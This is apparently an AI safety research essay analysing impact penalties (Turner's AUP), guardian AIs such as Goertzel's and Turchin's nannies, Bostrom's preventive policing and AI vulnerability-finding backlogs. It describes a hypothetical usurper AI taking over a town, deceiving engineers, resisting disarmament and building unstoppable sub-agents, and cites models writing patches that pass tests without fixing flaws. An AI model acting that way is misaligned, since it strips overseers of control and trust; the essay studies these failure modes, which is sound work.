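| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In October, the company reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that there were over 29,000 candidates and that its reviewers had checked about 6,000 of them.

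VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less favourable count. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The gap between 217 and 629 is mostly a matter of definition. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the higher figure includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report.

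Discovery outpaced repair on either count of patches. Between early September and early November, the number of candidates rose by about 11,800, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15. Anthropic's own count of patches rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even on that more generous count, the increase in candidates was more than fifty times the increase in patches. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) in May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's page, and 12% by November. But over the same period the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

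Sending more reports does not solve this, because maintainers then have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way.

AI can write patches too, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models of mid-2026 seldom wrote good ones for six serious and complicated flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

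The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. Cornelißen adds that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have fixed privately in their own products. Still, a list of thousands of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic names the program and the type of flaw only after its deadline for a private fix has passed.

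### Means of response

A protector can detect a threat in time and still have nothing ready to stop it. In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take over a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, and AI agents then carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that, by the institute's own timings, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to first respond, and needed another nine hours to contain the damage. The volunteers had to assemble in person.

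A program that could disconnect machines by itself would have cut most of that delay. It would also have let whoever controlled it shut down the institute's network at any moment.

Some responses need far more equipment in place than they will ever use. The Congressional Budget Office has priced a US national missile shield that includes satellites able to shoot down missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. Engaging ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). That is 780 per missile, because the satellites keep circling the Earth and only a few are close enough to any launch site at a given time. Someone who looked only at the system's size might reasonably conclude that it had a much more ambitious purpose.

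### Reserves and infrastructure

A capability can wear out before it is needed. Each satellite in Golden Dome's 7,800-satellite constellation would cost $22 million and last five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, and the constellation would cost $743 billion over 20 years. Maintaining it would require about 1,560 replacement satellites a year. If an AI ran the shield under a stepwise impact penalty, every replacement would count as a gain in ability, even though the shield stayed the same size.

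A protector also needs power, communications and spare parts that will survive the attack it is guarding against. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications describes a warning and command network of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which must work at all times, including during and after an attack. Duplicates and backup power are sensible precautions for such a network, but they would have a serious drawback in a protective AI, because a system that can keep running through an enemy attack may also keep running when its owners try to switch it off.

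### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny would have all four kinds of capability on a worldwide scale. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagines a system as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems online and in the physical world, control a massive number of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes.

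Goertzel would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time people should have worked out how to create one safely. Until then it would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

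His argument is largely about warning time, though he doesn't use the term. He thinks that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people will become less able to monitor what others are developing. He adds that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself without limit, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea, although he calls the prospect "odious".

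The warning-time test supports only part of this design. Worldwide surveillance follows from it if dangerous projects really are small and easy to hide. Control of household robots mostly doesn't. Goertzel also wants the Nanny to abolish disease and scarcity, and much of its equipment seems to be for that. (Alexey Turchin later proposed building a nanny out of narrow AI.)

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a more basic objection, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the idea. They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making any superintelligence friendly to people. Goertzel had already answered a similar objection. He thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself. His point about stability is fair, but the designers would still have to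 write down the right goals, which he admits is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny started work, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

Goertzel also considers Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. He replies that the argument applies to AIs that have to compete with others about as strong as themselves, whereas the Nanny would be stronger than any human and would have the goal of staying that way. This hardly makes the Nanny less worrying, because its designers would give it from the start the dominant position that Omohundro expected an AI to seek.

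### Bostrom's preventive policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what it would take to survive a technology that made mass destruction easy. He calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes and to solve global problems together, and people have a wide variety of motives. He imagines, for example, a history in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion with simple materials and an electric current.

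If one person could destroy a city after an afternoon's work at home, the first detectable sign might be that person starting work. By the warning-time test, the authorities would need to watch everyone all the time and have officers within a few minutes of everywhere. They would also need to stop almost every attempt, because if a thousand people tried it, a force that stopped 99.9% of them would still lose one city on average.

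According to The Next Web (2019), Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safer: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. For policing, he describes a scheme where everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions. AI would monitor the recordings at "freedom centres" and raise the alarm when someone seemed to be preparing an attack.

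Nick Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require mass surveillance, together with better ways of solving global problems. In the paper he says that this reason for building such a system is only about as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. A critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, also treats his argument as one consideration in favour that others could outweigh. One opposing consideration is that a worldwide surveillance system might become the tool of a permanent tyranny.

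The probability that Bostrom's hypothesis is true matters a great deal. Nobody knows of a weapon as easy to make as the one in his example, and most real threats need materials, equipment and helpers, which give other warning signs. If the hypothesis is true, though, a society that waited for proof might have no time to set up a protective system.

### Hardening, shared defence and surge capacity

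One way to reduce the capabilities any one guardian needs is to harden targets, so that attacks fail even if nobody detects them in time. For instance, a town that requires fire-resistant walls can manage with fewer fire engines.

Peterson and colleagues think the same approach could work for software. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, including capability-based security, in which each program gets only the permissions it needs. The small operating-system core seL4 has a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood a full-scale test attack. Such a proof holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is, even if it is a superhuman AI, but it assumes that the hardware behaves as intended.

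Their other main idea is to spread defence among many parties. They suggest a network of automatic monitors instead of one central watcher. The monitors would also watch one another, and would reveal information to humans only when it meets criteria everyone agreed on beforehand. William Binney tried something similar at the US National Security Agency with a system called Thinthread, which kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Peterson and colleagues would also like many advanced AIs to serve different owners, with none able to dominate, much as the US Constitution sets parts of the government against each other.

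Sharing defence in this way does not shorten build times, so the world as a whole still needs sensors and response forces in place before a threat appears. But each party holds only some of them, so anyone who wanted to misuse the whole system would need the others to cooperate.

Surge capacity is the ability to expand quickly from a small base. A factory that makes flu vaccine in normal years might switch to a new vaccine in a pandemic, and a town can train volunteers who have other jobs. Surge capacity shortens build time, so fewer capabilities fail the warning-time test. The factory and the volunteers must still be in place before a threat appears, but they have other uses and don't give a guardian much power from day to day.

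### Threats that remain

Hardening is slow because the world already runs on insecure software. Peterson and colleagues expect that most developers will not adopt a secure method if it costs even 3% more than the usual one. They think a major attack would probably lead people to spend more on familiar methods that don't work. They compare the problem to earthquake safety, where building codes make owners strengthen old buildings gradually, as they renovate. The Glasswing backlog suggests that even repairing individual flaws takes a long time. Until the work is finished, someone will need to watch old systems, such as electricity grid software, and respond within minutes.

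Secure software also can't protect a computer whose manufacturer has hidden a trap door in the chip. Peterson and colleagues describe a processor that could guard against this, but it would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary one, and they don't expect anyone to adopt it.

Hardening does less for people and cities than for computers. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks would slow an engineered virus, but if it spread widely before anyone became ill, the outbreak would be large by the time doctors noticed it. Surge capacity could then deliver a vaccine in 100 days at best. Surge capacity can't help against a missile that arrives in 30 minutes, so the sensors and any interceptors have to be ready beforehand, whether one guardian runs them or several countries do.

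A shared defence is vulnerable if one party gets ahead of the others. Peterson and colleagues would like rival powers to design a joint defence against advanced weapons and switch it on at the same moment. They concede that one side might build its part first and decide to attack. They also see no simple way to prevent a war that nobody wants, since each side would have a reason to strike before the other could.

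## Why the penalty treats a protector and a usurper alike

Turner conceded early on that AUP hinders protectors. He wrote that it probably wouldn't allow any plan by which an AI could single-handedly make the future stable and good. Such an AI would need power, for instance to stop a dangerous superintelligence before it grew strong. AUP is meant to prevent catastrophes by keeping bad agents from gaining power, but it "symmetrically impedes otherwise-good agents". He added that it makes little sense to speak of a "low-impact singleton", where a singleton is one agent that controls the whole world.

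Even a guardian AI that looks after a single town, far short of a singleton, has the same trouble with the penalty, and the numbers are easy to follow at that scale.

### One force and two builders

Suppose the AI that runs the town can set up a general response force, with vehicles, drones, trained crews and a control centre, that could deal with a fire, a flood or an armed attack. The town is offering the money for it today only, so if the AI does nothing, it will never have the force.

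The AI has four auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, its attainable utility for each is 10, a total of 40. With the force, the figures would be 18, 16, 14 and 16. The gains of 8, 6, 4 and 6 add up to 24, so the scaled penalty is 24/40, or 0.6.

Suppose first that the AI is a guardian. An attack that would do 20 units of harm has a 2% chance of happening, and the force would prevent it, so protection is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The guardian's net score for building is 0.4 − 0.6λ, which is positive only if λ is below 0.67.

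Now suppose the AI is a usurper that would do best by taking control of the town, perhaps because its designers specified its goal incorrectly. The same force is worth 4 to it. Its net score is 4 − 0.6λ, so it builds the force whenever λ is below 6.67.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Guardian's net score | Usurper's net score | Who builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +3.70 | both |
| 0.67 | just below 0 | +3.60 | usurper only |
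| 2 | −0.80 | +2.80 | usurper only |
| 7 | −3.80 | −0.20 | neither |

Any λ that stops the usurper also stops the guardian, and a wide range of λ values stops only the guardian. The default of 0.67 in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds is just inside that range.

These figures are invented, and other figures could reverse the order. Since both AIs face the same penalty, a designer can stop the usurper without also stopping the guardian only if the force is worth more to the guardian. That seems unlikely in general, because the guardian benefits only if an attack comes, while the usurper can use the force at any time. For the force to be worth 4 to the guardian, the chance of an attack would have to be 20%.

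Designers could try to make the guardian's rewards outweigh the penalty by increasing them, for example by scoring the harm at 200 instead of 20. But multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, and it makes any mistake in the goal ten times as rewarding too. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on the task score would also restrict how much designers could raise the rewards.

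With λ at 2, the guardian would build a force only if it put the chance of attack above 6%. The risk to a town may not get that high until the first signs of an attack appear, and by then a force that takes 30 days to build will probably be too late.

### Why the scores are equal

The AUP penalty depends only on how the situation after an action compares with the situation after doing nothing. Both builders reach the same situation, so they get the same penalty.

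The AI's actual goal affects only the task reward, R(s,a), so the penalty does not depend on its intentions. The figures of 18, 16, 14 and 16 measure what someone could do with the vehicles and crews, regardless of who bought them or why. The same is true of POWER, because it averages over possible goals instead of using the agent's actual one.

The claim that both builders reach the same situation depends on the guardian needing a general force. The guardian in the example does need one, because it doesn't know what kind of emergency will come. Another guardian might be content with equipment that is useful only for protection, or with a force that stays locked until other people release it. A usurper would not, so their situations would differ, and their penalties might too.

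The usurper incurs nearly all of its penalty when it builds the force, and little more when it uses the force to take over. Once the force exists, each auxiliary Q-value already includes the best use of it, which for many goals might be taking over the town. Suppose taking over is the best next move for all four goals and would work as well one step later. With a discount rate of 0.996, waiting a step lowers each Q-value by 0.4%, so the penalty for taking over now is about 0.004, compared with 0.6 for building the force.

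One of Turner's readers similarly pointed out that an agent can do great damage with resources it already has. Turner thinks the harm comes from changes in who has power. If an agent already has a lot of power and this hasn't been catastrophic, he said, its continued existence isn't much of a threat. That is reasonable for an agent that has had many chances to abuse its power, but less reassuring for an emergency force, which may sit unused for years without anyone learning how its owner would use it.

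The town's deadline matters for the same reason. If the offer stayed open, doing nothing today would only delay the AI briefly, and the one-step penalty for building would be close to zero for both the guardian and the usurper. Calculating the penalty over several steps would help only if the offer expired within those steps.

### The price of needing no values

AUP needs no information about human values, which Turner saw as a great strength. But whether a force protects a town or oppresses it depends on what the residents want, so a formula that leaves out their wishes cannot distinguish the two.

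Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described the difficulty more generally in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started. Shah thought an impact measure was unlikely to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful all at once. He expected a strong tradeoff between the first two qualities and usefulness. A general response force illustrates this, since the penalty setting that rules out its worst use also rules out its best.

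Another contributor to the discussion argued that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so an AI constrained only by AUP might still do a good deal of smaller harm. On this view, people couldn't safely use it to invent a better widget and would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where some harm is worth accepting. Together with Turner's concession, this leaves few uses for such an AI, because much of the work that would justify the risk requires power.

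Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that low impact is the right goal. Turner's version of the post, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, quotes him at length. Christiano wants AI systems that help people design and enforce agreements on dangerous technology, negotiate with one another, and manage the effects of AI. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes have a higher objective impact than the intended ones. An AI that enforces a treaty against a determined violator changes the course of events a great deal, and so does the violator. He thought low impact would be the right aim if people had already agreed not to transform the world with AI and were worried only about doing so by accident, but he considered this quite unlikely.

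### Installing, repairing and dismantling the force

With a stepwise baseline, the penalty measures change from one moment to the next, so it depends on how a guardian acquires its force and what happens to that force afterwards.

If people set up the force before they switch the AI on, the AI's attainable utilities total 64 whether it acts or not, so the penalty is zero. It would also be zero for a force ten times as large. People could therefore install what the guardian needs and rely on the penalty to limit additions, but they would have to foresee those needs. And if they have made a usurper by mistake, it starts with everything it needs and incurs only a tiny penalty for using it. The penalty for additions would also be smaller, since a second force that added another 24 would incur a penalty of 24/64, or 0.375, instead of 0.6.

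Equipment wears out and has to be replaced. The missile shield, for example, would need about 1,560 new satellites a year. Suppose the town's force loses a tenth of its original gain, or 2.4, each year without repairs. The AI's attainable utilities fall to 61.6 if it does nothing and stay at 64 if it makes the repairs, so the penalty for each year's repairs is 2.4/61.6, or 0.039. After 16 years, the repair penalties add up to more than the penalty for building the force.

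If each repair preserves a tenth of the protection, it is worth 0.04 to the guardian, which will make repairs only if λ is below about 1.03. The same repair is worth 0.4 to the usurper, which will make repairs until λ reaches about 10.3. A λ of 7 would therefore stop a usurper from building a force but not from maintaining one that people had given it, while a guardian with the same λ would let the force fall apart.

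*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses a penalty in the opposite direction, to encourage upkeep. Its example agent can make electric cars and incurs a penalty if it loses that ability. Designers could add similar terms for many other goals to keep the agent's sensors and machinery flexible. A floor of 60 on total attainable utility would give a guardian and a usurper the same reason to repair their forces before they fell any lower.

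The paper also considers how such terms would affect the sub-agents that an agent builds to work for it. In an uncertain world with limited resources, the terms should lead the agent to build only sub-agents it can easily stop or redirect. But in some competitive situations, an agent can win by creating a sub-agent that nobody can stop. A guardian facing a determined attacker might well be in that position, since an automatic response that no one can call off is a strong deterrent.

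In the AXRP interview, Filan asked about changing the baseline so that the agent would compare its action with maintaining its present level of power instead of with doing nothing. Repairs would then incur no penalty, and neglecting them would incur a penalty of 2.4/64, or 0.0375. Turner found the idea plausible but pointed out a flaw. In his example, an agent stands beside a conveyor belt from which a piece of sushi is about to fall. The agent has no reason to touch the sushi, but losing it would close off some options, so the new baseline would lead the agent to stop it from falling.

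A guardian would have a similar incentive when people decided to reduce its force. If they scrapped half of it, the guardian's total attainable utility would fall from 64 to 52. Under Filan's baseline, the guardian would incur a penalty of 12/64, or about 0.19, for letting them do it and none for stopping them. The guardian would keep its force in good repair, but it would also have a motive to resist disarmament.

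Dismantling the whole force lowers the total from 64 to 40. AUP counts losses as well as gains, so an AI that dismantles the force itself incurs a penalty of 24/64, or 0.375. If only gains counted, it would incur no penalty. Suppose a guardian under AUP could build a force for each emergency and dismantle it afterwards. Each time, it would incur 0.6 for building and 0.375 for dismantling, or 0.975 in all. Keeping the force in repair incurs 0.039 a year. Ignoring discounting, keeping the force incurs a smaller penalty unless emergencies are more than 25 years apart, so a penalty meant to limit power can give an AI a reason to keep it.

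The result is different if people take the force apart themselves. Under the ordinary baseline, doing nothing then leads to a total of 40, so the guardian gets no penalty for letting them continue and a penalty of 24/40, or 0.6, for stopping them. AUP therefore gives a guardian a reason to let others disarm it but no reason to disarm itself.

Looking ahead causes another difficulty, because most building work happens in stages. Turner described it to Filan with the example of the open door and the wind. An agent that looks ahead compares opening the door and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all, so it incurs a penalty for a broken vase even if it plans to close the door a moment later. Closing the door then saves the vase, and the agent may incur a second penalty for that change. Similarly, a guardian that has to shut off a water main for an hour to connect a new fire station would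 incur a penalty as if the town were going to stay without water, and then perhaps another for turning the water back on.

One possible remedy is for an agent to undo the side effects of the steps it takes toward its goal, such as by closing a door it opened, but leave the effects of achieving the goal alone. Another is to treat changes caused by people differently from changes caused by things like the wind. Turner suspected that both rules would get messy and leave loopholes in unusual cases. Neither would help much with a standing force, because it is a means to an end for both the guardian and the usurper.

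### Preparation under the own-goal version

Turner's version of the penalty based on the agent's own goal can leave a rescue unpenalised, because the reward comes immediately. The formula penalises future value, so it does penalise preparation, whose value lies entirely in the future.

The size of the preparation turns out not to matter. Suppose that preparing is the AI's best plan, and that neither preparing nor pausing earns any reward on this step. Then V(s) is γF(a) and Q(s,do nothing) is γF(do nothing), where γ is the discount rate. The penalty becomes:

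λ × (F(a) − F(do nothing)) / (γF(a) − γF(do nothing)) = λ/γ

The difference between the two futures cancels out of the penalty, which is about λ when the discount rate is close to 1. A smoke alarm that improves the AI's future by 0.1 therefore incurs the same penalty as an army that improves it by 100. If the AI incurs no penalties later, it will build anything that improves its future by more than about λ. With λ at 1, it will build the army but not the smoke alarm.

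The total penalty depends on the number of steps. If a fire station takes ten steps to build, each step brings the finished station closer than a pause would, so each incurs a penalty of about λ. A station that raises the value of the town's future from 10 to 12 is then worth building only if λ is below about 0.2. If the AI could build it in one step, the limit would be about 2.

A reader asked Turner about this problem using the example of a paperclip robot. The robot can't make a paperclip in one step, so it can only begin by moving its arm toward the wire. The formula penalises that movement because it makes paperclips more attainable. The reader wondered how such a robot could ever do anything clever, like building a new kind of machine, when the reward came only after many steps.

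Turner replied that the robot adds up rewards over time, so it could still accept a penalty now in return for a large reward later. He had wanted an agent to use the resources it had without gaining more. But he agreed it was weird to penalise an agent for moving toward its objective, and said this was one reason he wasn't satisfied with the formula. He had come to prefer penalising an agent's average gain across several goals.

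Designers could also reward preparation directly. If the town gave the AI a bonus of 2 for finishing the station in one step, then V(s) would be 2 + 12 = 14, while doing nothing would still be worth 10. The penalty would be λ × 2/4, half of what it was, and the AI would build the station as long as λ was below 8. A usurper that built the station would get the same bonus. Rewarding preparation this way is called reward shaping and is common in reinforcement learning, but it works only for preparations that people have thought of, and a guardian is supposed to prepare for threats that they haven't.

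Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the exemption for immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the AI to pursue that reward as hard as it can. Suppose a guardian earned a reward for every suspect it detained. It could detain anyone who looked slightly suspicious without penalty, as long as this didn't improve its future prospects, but it would still incur a penalty of λ for installing a smoke alarm.

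### Turner's reply about the task reward

Turner gave two reasons to expect useful work from AUP agents. The first is that the task reward still carries information about what people want. For example, an AUP agent rewarded for making paperclips prefers plans that make some paperclips.

This helps a guardian take precautions that add little to its general ability. Suppose the town's AI could install smoke alarms, which would raise its total attainable utility from 40 to 42 and prevent harm worth 0.2. The penalty would be 2/40, or 0.05, so the AI would install the alarms at any λ below 4. With λ at 2, the town would have smoke alarms but no response force. A town that faced only fires might not need much more.

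The task reward helps much less with choosing λ. Turner proved a theorem about designers who start with a high λ and lower it until the AI does something satisfactory. They want a safety margin, so that λ would have to fall a good deal further before a catastrophic plan became the AI's best choice. Suppose task scores run from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees that λ can fall by a factor of m beyond the point where a satisfactory plan appears if:

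(impact of the smallest catastrophe) / (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ m / (gap in score between the best and worst reasonable plans)

If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the gap is at least 0.3, then m can be 3, and designers could overshoot by a factor of almost three without disaster.

The reasonable plan is to build the response force for protection, and the catastrophic plan is to build it for a takeover. Their impacts are the same, so the left side of the inequality is 1. The gap can't be larger than 1, so m can't be either, and the theorem guarantees no margin. This doesn't prove that lowering λ would end badly, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But it could if, for example, the designers start with λ at 10 and have unknowingly made a usurper. When λ falls below 6.67, the AI sets up a response force, as they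 hoped a guardian would, so they stop lowering λ.

A designer who knew that a real guardian should wait until λ fell below 0.67 might find this suspicious. But that threshold depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, and nobody knows either very accurately.

*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests another approach, in which designers phase out the penalty as the AI gathers evidence about what people value. An AI might start with laundry and dishes and end up running a company. If λ started at 7 and halved each year, the town's guardian would be free to build its force after four years, and the town would go without it until then. The AI would also need some way other than building the force to show that its goals were good, because a usurper would build the force sooner.

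The same essay describes a more limited role for impact penalties, in an AI that performs one important task to give people more time to solve the alignment problem. A penalty suits a single task better than a guardian's job because the task ends and needs no annual repairs. The essay is not very optimistic about this plan either, since it would require very advanced coordination, and an AI with a penalty might be unable to compete with AIs that have none.

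Turner also worried about competition. He told Filan that even if researchers could reliably adjust an AI's impact, companies would be under pressure to allow a little more than their rivals did. Each would decide independently, so the least cautious one would determine the outcome. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he wrote that the first person to set the impact too high, or to abandon the measure, "ends the game". If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. A guardian with a strict penalty would be poorly placed to stop that developer's AI, because the penalty would have kept it from preparing.

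### Turner's reply about switching the agent off

Turner's other reason for optimism is that an AUP agent hasn't gained power over people, so they can switch it off if they don't like what it is doing. The agent can predict this, so it has what he called "approval incentives".

The penalty can differ for a guardian and a usurper if the AI looks far enough ahead to predict how the town will react to the force. If the town would approve, the AI's attainable utilities rise from 40 to 64, and the penalty is 24/40, or 0.6. If the town would switch it off, they fall from 40 to 0, and the penalty is 40/40, or 1. Under a rule that counts only gains, being switched off adds no penalty, so this incentive to avoid it disappears. But an AI that expected to be switched off would also expect to lose whatever it hoped to achieve with the force, and that would deter it much more than the penalty.

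Turner had once considered building people's approval into the baseline. He told Filan about a scheme where doing nothing would mean pressing a button that asked engineers to inspect the agent's plan, then waiting a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down. He hadn't thought about such schemes for some time, because he had become more pessimistic about using AUP for such ambitious purposes. That wait would be acceptable for a fire station, but too long for a response to an intruder who needs half an hour.

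This depends on whether the engineers can tell a guardian from a usurper, and they would inspect the same vehicles and crews in both cases. If they couldn't tell, they would approve both or reject both. A usurper would also have a strong reason to deceive them. Turner said that AUP doesn't really help against manipulation, except where the agent would manipulate people to gain power. He also said he wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

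The reply also assumes that the agent has not gained power over people, but a well-equipped guardian may already have that power. A force that can stop armed attackers might also be able to stop engineers from reaching the off switch. If people installed that force, the penalty is zero because the AI gained no power through its own actions, but the AI still has the force.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes protecting the switch more directly, by giving an AI several goals in strict order of priority. Keeping the switch working and being cautious about irreversible effects both rank above the task, so the AI considers the task only to choose among actions that do equally well on every higher goal. This would protect the switch even from a guardian with a large force. But if building a force reduced the AI's caution score at all, no amount of protection could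 make up for it, and the guardian would never build one. For a guardian, the ranking would work like a penalty with an infinitely high λ.

The paper also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. An AI could accept every correction and still do more harm than good, or do a great deal of good while refusing to be corrected. So a working switch doesn't guarantee the town's safety, and using it leaves the town without the guardian's protection while the guardian is off. If a takeover would do the town 100 units of harm and the force is worth 0.4 units, the town should switch the guardian off whenever the chance that it is a usurper is above 0.4%. People who can see only vehicles and crews may never be able to establish that the chance is lower than that.

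## Building capabilities that serve only one purpose

The town's response force can do almost anything, so it is at least as useful to a usurper as to a guardian. A capability that helps with only one job should add much less power, and it may be enough for some of a guardian's work.

### Interceptors over a power station

Suppose the town fears a drone strike on its power station. Instead of the general force, the AI could install interceptor drones that can't leave the airspace above the station. They would prevent the same harm, so they are worth 0.4 to a guardian. But they help with only one of the AI's four auxiliary goals, keeping the station running, raising that goal's attainable utility from 10 to 18. The penalty is 8/40, or 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the general force. The guardian therefore installs the interceptors if λ is below 2, but would build the general force only if λ were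 below 0.67.

A usurper can do little with drones that never leave the power station. Suppose they are worth 0.1 to it, against 4 for the general force. With λ at 1, the net scores are:

| | Guardian | Usurper |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| General force | −0.2 | +3.4 |

Both AIs still incur the same penalty for the same equipment, but the drones, unlike the general force, are worth more to the guardian than to the other AI.

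If the town offers both the drones and the general force, however, the penalty keeps a usurper from choosing the general force only when λ is above 6.67, and at that level a guardian wouldn't install even the drones. Something that gave the same protection would be worth building at such a λ only if it added less than 2.4 to the AI's total attainable utility of 40. So the town itself has to rule out the general force before the penalty is useful.

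### Vaccine stocks and laboratories

A store of smallpox vaccine protects people from smallpox and does almost nothing else. A general-purpose laboratory could develop a vaccine against a new virus, but much of the same equipment and skill could make a virus more dangerous. The laboratory would also raise an AI's attainable utility for many unrelated goals, such as developing drugs or improving crops, so the AUP penalty for building it would be far higher.

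A narrow capability can still give its owner a lot of power. A weapon that could only destroy the town would have a single use, but threatening to use it would serve many goals. Likewise, whoever held the only vaccine in a smallpox outbreak could demand almost anything for it. A prudent AI would stock the vaccine in normal times, when an outbreak seemed unlikely and the prospect of such bargaining would add little to its attainable utilities. When the outbreak came, the AI would already have the vaccine, so under a stepwise baseline its new bargaining power would incur no penalty.

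### Sensors that answer one question

Guardians face the same choice with sensors, and it matters more there because the broadest layer of detection watches everyone. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build systems that reveal only what people have agreed they should. These systems enforce set limits on who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents, which a guard would see by opening it.

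Most information comes bundled with other information. Film that shows whether a suspect was in the street also shows everyone else who was there. Once people have a copy, nothing technical limits what they do with it. A trusted overseer could look at everything and pass on only the relevant part, but then the overseer knows more than anyone. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, and a guardian AI that watched everybody and reported only threats would be a clear example.

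Structured transparency has five properties. Suppose a protective AI wants to know whether anyone has ordered the DNA of a dangerous virus from the companies that make DNA to order. Input privacy means the computers running the search can't read the orders. Output privacy means nobody can use an alarm to work out what other customers bought. Input verification shows that the data really came from the companies, and output verification shows that the computers ran the search everyone agreed on. Flow governance settles who can change the search.

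Cryptographers have tools for most of this. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process data that it can't read, but requires much more computation. Secure multi-party computation does the same by splitting the work among several parties, who have to exchange many more messages. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can infer about one person from a published statistic. In 2020 the field still lacked general-purpose software to make input privacy practical for widespread use.

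Flow governance is probably the most important property for a guardian. Someone with a bomb-sniffing dog who wanted to find banned books would have to train another dog, but a program that looks for a virus in orders can look for anything else as soon as someone changes the query. Multi-party computation can require several parties to agree before the query changes. Those parties would also have to limit the number of queries, because twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one person among a million.

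Trask and colleagues call these tools "morally agnostic" because a company could analyse people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. The tools also depend on someone having chosen a good question, and a protective AI looking for a threat nobody has described doesn't have one.

### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

A narrow AI can have very broad uses. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so the world needs a temporary way to prevent one. His nanny would have only limited intelligence and would rely on large amounts of data and other resources, unlike Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would itself be superintelligent and therefore hard to control.

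His plan has four steps. First, the intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to take over the world) and makes sure that it has one. Second, it takes over the world. Third, it sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control AI research, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Fourth, it bans advanced AI research or lets that research proceed slowly along a safe path.

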